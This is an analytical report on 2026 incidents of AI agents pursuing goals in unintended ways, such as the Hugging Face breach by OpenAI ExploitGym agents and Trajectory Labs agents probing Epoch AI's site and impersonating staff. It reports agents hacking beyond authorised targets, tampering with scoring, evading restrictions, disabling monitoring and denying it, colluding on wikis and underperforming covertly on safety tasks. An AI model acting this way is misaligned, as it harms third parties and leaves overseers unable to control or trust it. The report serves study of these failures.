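A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Nobody had requested the attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, describes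 the targets as simulated maintainers of open-source software.

OpenAI's cyber classifiers, one of the protections it puts around the model, are filters meant to block dangerous uses. They were off during the test, so the rates are a poor estimate of how often customers would see such attacks. Having them off does make it easier to separate the model's behavior from the effects of the scaffold, because the filters would have hidden what the model tends to do without them.

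As in *ImpossibleBench*, though, the rates count only successes. Astra is the more capable model, so it might complete more attacks without attempting them more often. The number of attempts, including failed ones, would measure propensity better.

A separate simulation ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket reports 34 flags for serious misconduct by Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's flagged actions included using a service's credentials to read private Slack messages and changing a script to get past a safeguard. It also searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, despite having fewer flags overall. Socket concludes that Astra behaved better in the settings tested, but that this does not show it will stay within scope everywhere. A model can evidently behave better than another across a broad range of tasks but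 worse in a setting that offers a particular shortcut, a difference that a single misconduct rate for each model would hide.

### Agents told never to give up

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, asked agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems that it attributed to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. There were ten problems, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. The prompt repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that the company wanted to know whether agents would take unauthorised actions in this situation with the model provider's built-in protections switched on.

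On 20 October, about 40 of the agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and private evaluation records. Epoch's staff noticed the activity and opened a channel for the agents to write to them. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, some under the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened from the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

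The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents recognised the copy and reached the real site again, despite further restrictions. Epoch knowingly took part in more tests from 26 October, and its live site received about 65,000 more requests. The agents also shared methods on a message board they had made. OpenAI's agents had done the same in the July attack on Hugging Face, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

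Epoch AI's incident report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, describes three events in October in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, and states that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but TecnoAndroid reports that Epoch has not independently verified this. If the identification is wrong, the test is not evidence about Gemini, though it still shows what some current model did with this goal and prompt.

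Trajectory Labs maintains that it never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, as Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports. It admits that it should have obtained Epoch's consent before the first test. Without an order to attack, the agents were not simply following explicit instructions, but the prompt could still have been a cause. An honest agent would have reported that the problems did not exist and then stopped, but the prompt forbade it to stop.

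To measure the effect of the persistence instruction, researchers would need to run the same agents on the same nonexistent problems without it. They could add a third group whose prompt invited the agents to report if the task was impossible. The press accounts of the test mention no such comparison. The runs with different network restrictions do not measure this effect, because they changed the agents' network access but not their instructions.

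The closest available evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues' experiment, which gave models the option to stop. This option reduced GPT-5's cheating by 45 percentage points, so forbidding an agent to stop could plausibly increase misconduct substantially. But the option had a large effect on o3 as well and not on Opus 4.1, and nobody has published the equivalent comparison for Gemini 4 Argon. Tricking a test in its own workspace is also much less extreme for an agent than impersonating a stranger's employees, so an instruction that encourages the first may not be enough to produce the second.

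An impossible task may also have some effect without such an instruction. In July 2026, AISI, the UK institute behind the GPT-6 Astra simulation, tested seven models with internet access on cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI found the agents more persistent than expected and thought that nearly impossible tasks may have pushed them toward more creative methods. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or the open internet, and had turned off the cyber misuse filters, so this case does not isolate the effect of impossibility either.

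AutoGPT's instruction not to seek help and openJiuwen's automatic message to continue are milder versions of the persistence instruction. Such messages can help on a solvable task, but the scaffold usually cannot determine whether the task is solvable. If it keeps sending the agent back to work, it needs to let the agent finish by reporting that the task is impossible.

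## Incidents in which agents pursued goals in unintended ways

The Trajectory Labs test became an incident once its agents reached a live website. Investigators of an incident have to work backwards from the damage to the agent's goal, permissions and surroundings, and judge how much each contributed.

The incidents that companies and researchers described in 2026 had three main causes. Some agents pursued a test score in ways the test's designers had ruled out, some misread the scope of their task, and some followed an instruction so literally that they defeated its purpose. The largest incident, an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, began with agents trying to pass a test.

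### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can break into software. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident together. METR reports that agents were told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store.

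ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the target cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Part of this gap may arise because agents with easy tasks finish early and have less time to find other agents.

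OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave text in the package store where other agents would see it, and asked for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They assigned work to one another, set up mailboxes and sometimes gave up their own chance of passing so that they could gather information for the others.

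The agents worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but most did not think this was enough. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would also check their records to see whether they had used the specified weakness. So they looked for ways to swap the targets for easier ones, falsify their records or tamper with the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

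The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs stored there would show how the scorer worked. When one agent found a way in on 11 July, hundreds of others dropped their projects to join. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied private data, including four code repositories. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

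Agents then gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI itself. An alert about this on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it linked its agents to the breach that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

METR had an AI model label the motives that 100 agents expressed in their written reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model could assign more than one motive to an agent.

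| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared servers or credentials | 66 |
| See what turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. METR did not check the labels in detail, and the two motives are hard to separate because agents also looked for the records as clues about the scorer.

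METR's evidence contradicts an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. One agent noted that "the user only authorizes target server", and another decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. But these doubts rarely changed what agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found no agent that tried to alert a person.

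### Prompt, environment and model in the attack

The original prompt did not ask for the attack, but it may have contributed indirectly, because an agent that expects to fail for using the wrong route has a reason to hide the route it took. Agents on the message board also began to treat one another's messages as instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an exchange in which an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

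The environment combined impossible tasks with a shared service that had security flaws. It also let some agents reason far more than OpenAI's products allow. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the board, probably in part because they had more time to find it.

People could also have intervened earlier. OpenAI staff noticed an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

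An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. These shares depend on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model, as well as on how likely each agent was to join. If OpenAI launched 19 times as many agents on the internal model, then agents on the two models were equally likely to join. At OpenAI's request, METR's report omits some figures about the launches.

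The model's training is better evidence of the model's part in the attack. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the model. The agents had also used the package store to exchange messages during training. The attack therefore can't be attributed to the model or the environment alone, because flaws in the training environment helped form the model's habits.

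After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a production scaffold and system prompt instead of the sparse set-up used for evaluations. The prompt and the rest of the scaffold changed together, so their effects can't be separated. OpenAI names ChatGPT's scaffold in one passage and Codex's in another, so it is unclear which was used. It also deactivated the internal model after the attack, so the test may have used a different one. Even a hundredfold reduction can leave many cases in a large run, such as 100 among 20,000 agents if half would otherwise compromise infrastructure.

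Changing the model can have a large effect too. In another test based on the incident, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks without its production safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. This does not rule out occasional failures by Astra, since even zero in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. OpenAI had also trained Astra with a focus on the behaviours that caused the attack, so it may do better on this test than in unfamiliar situations. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Astra took some out-of-scope actions in AISI's simulations even when the scope was stated explicitly. Apollo Research, which also tests models, found that Astra recognised evaluations much more often than Sol, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

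### Other agents that pursued a score

Agents have also colluded by sharing answers to a task. Collusion.wiki documents about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public wikis, mostly on a 25-year-old German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. The agents seem to have had a timed research task, usually with five questions. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question but only 65 seconds for a later one. The agents could read the web but were not supposed to write to it. They found a way to post anyway, and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. One agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it gave a backup page a name starting with ZZZ.

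The researchers attribute the posts to internal OpenAI agents. The agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits on the main wiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Visits from OpenAI's office network began on 21 June, and the posts almost stopped the next day. This is strong circumstantial evidence of who ran the agents, but it does less to explain why they colluded. The task design was probably a major cause, because many agents got questions that others had already answered, and the short time limits made those answers valuable. Without the agents' private reasoning, the researchers cannot tell how many knew they were breaking a rule.

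AISI's cybersecurity tests of July 2026 come closest to comparing models. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI counted 17 such actions by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anadolu reports that in the most serious case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts that imitated real people to get access to a service for attempted attacks, then tried to hide what it had done.

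Mythos 5's 17 actions and Sol's two exaggerate the difference between the models, because one run can include several actions. If no other model took any, Sol's actions came from one or two runs and Mythos 5's from eight or nine. Seven models shared the 122 runs, which would be about 17 each if AISI divided them equally. Eight or nine runs out of 17, compared with one or two, would be fairly good evidence that the models differ. But Anadolu does not report whether the run counts or set-ups matched. Mythos 5 may have had more runs, harder challenges or a larger budget, so the ratio of 17 to two is not a reliable measure of how prone each model is to such actions.

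### Agents that misread their scope

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had escaped from them three times. The tests were misconfigured, which led to breaches of real organisations. An agent told to attack practice targets can attack a real company without any change in its goal if the boundary of the exercise is wrong. The test environment is therefore the most obvious cause, although a more cautious model might have recognised a real target and stopped.

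A coding agent can misread the scope of its task without leaving its assigned workspace. On 6 October, a programmer at OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra copy code from another project. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti AI disattivano i controlli*, that code had no system for monitoring the agent, and Astra took this as a reason to remove the monitoring from the programmer's code. When the programmer asked whether it had removed the monitoring, Astra said no.

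Copying the reference code too closely could explain why Astra removed the monitoring component, but not its denial. Astra may have been trying to deceive the programmer, or it may have given an inaccurate account of its work, as Kimi K3 did when it claimed to have verified tasks it had failed. OpenAI could test whether Astra specifically avoids monitoring by giving it reference code that lacks a different component of similar size. If Astra removes that component just as often, careless copying is the better explanation for the removal.

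The scope of a task can also change when the user sends a new message. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes treated a message meant to guide their work as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its limits. A scaffold can reduce this risk by restating the limits with each new message, but the model must still determine which instructions apply.

Some cases are harder to classify. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to covertly forward a user's outgoing messages to someone with no right to see them, though it did not run the scripts. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that this happened after a reset of the agent's context. The reset may have removed information about the task, but OpenAI suspects, though it is not certain, that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions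 hidden in material an agent reads.

### Agents that took an instruction literally

On 3 October, an OpenAI agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system and had an instruction not to send Slack messages. TechCentral.ie reports that the agent took this as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team. The instruction was old, according to TecnoAndroid, and presumably meant that the agent itself should not send messages.

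The agent's justification came from the prompt, but the agent could act only because it had permission to change the alerts. A scaffold could have blocked such changes regardless of how the model interpreted the instruction. OpenAI also found several cases in which agents had launched software with monitoring switched off. The company does not know whether its models are overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

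Similar behaviour has occurred outside AI companies. Anadolu describes an Australian man who reportedly used an agent to get a place in a popular Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, reserved a place further ahead than the rules allowed and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. He got what he asked for, but presumably expected the agent to follow the gym's rules. The article does not identify the model or give the wording of the request, so readers cannot tell whether he encouraged the agent to get a place by any means. The gym's weak security also contributed, since a secure system would have allowed only ordinary bookings.

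### The limits of incident reports

Incident reports rarely include the number of runs that went well. Ten incidents in a thousand tasks would be alarming, but ten in a hundred million might be fewer than human workers would cause. The simulation that compared serious flags for Astra and Sol over more than 54,000 coding tasks is an exception, although OpenAI ran it on its own models.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour. About 25 involved deception, including five in which the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer review. A collection like this, though systematic, doesn't establish how often agents deceive people across all their runs, or what share of their misbehaviour involves deception. People may be more likely to record an incident if it involves deception, while the most successful deceptions may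 never be noticed. The report also found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. That figure is a rate, but it comes from hard evaluations rather than ordinary use.

Much of the evidence also comes from the companies whose agents misbehaved, which cannot report incidents they have not found and may delay reporting others. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated two new incidents "critical" but had discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

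In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged incidents. Inc. Russia reports that most had not previously been public, and that the suit also mentions the German wiki and Australian government websites. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and argues that every major developer faces such risks. If the allegations are accurate, the published cases are probably a small selection.

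METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more independent, but OpenAI chose its dates and could remove confidential information. The investigators spent six days at the company. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to do so, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI has since announced a pilot in which METR and three other organisations can examine training data and experimental models, though OpenAI can still withhold some material.

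Monitoring is also better at finding dramatic misconduct than poor work. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi relays an OpenAI finding that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned.

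OpenAI found stronger evidence in a controlled comparison that gave Astra matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. An OpenAI researcher thinks Astra may find the safety tasks suspicious but avoid refusing openly, and knows of no evidence that it underperforms strategically. If the researcher's explanation is right, the instruction amplified a tendency from training, though no single failed session would have shown this.

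### Whether "rogue AI" is the right term

The headlines of both Forlini articles call the agents rogue. The technology chief of Modal, a cloud company, also called them rogue. The agents had used software belonging to one of Modal's customers in the Hugging Face attack. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the technology chief but files the episode under "accidental cyberattacks".

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that people should not treat every such incident as evidence of rogue AI. He accepts that the agents pursued their goals in unintended ways, but thinks this is far from the science-fiction scenario in which AI rapidly becomes too intelligent to control. He also suspects companies such as OpenAI of exaggerating what their systems can do, because this attracts investment and could lead to regulation centred on large developers.

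Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, replies that the behaviour is hard to dismiss as publicity because similar behaviour has since appeared in other organisations' tests, including AISI's. Meta has also disclosed that one of its models breached another company during a test. Hugging Face announced its breach four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved, which supports Schneier's view. A commercial motive could affect how OpenAI describes the attack, but it doesn't explain the attack itself well.

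Schneier does not think the agents were malicious either. He compares them to a genie that grants a wish in a way the person did not want. He and Thickstun therefore disagree mostly about how much the incidents matter.

"Rogue" can mean that people have lost control of an agent or that the agent has a goal of its own. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed mainly at containment and detection. It failed to constrain its agents for 11 days after the first message on the main board, but it began stopping the runs soon after it investigated the alert on 19 July.

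There is less evidence that the agents had a goal of their own. Most were trying to pass the test they had been given, and some came to put the group's success ahead of their own. But many of the agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised and took part anyway, so it was not just a misunderstanding.
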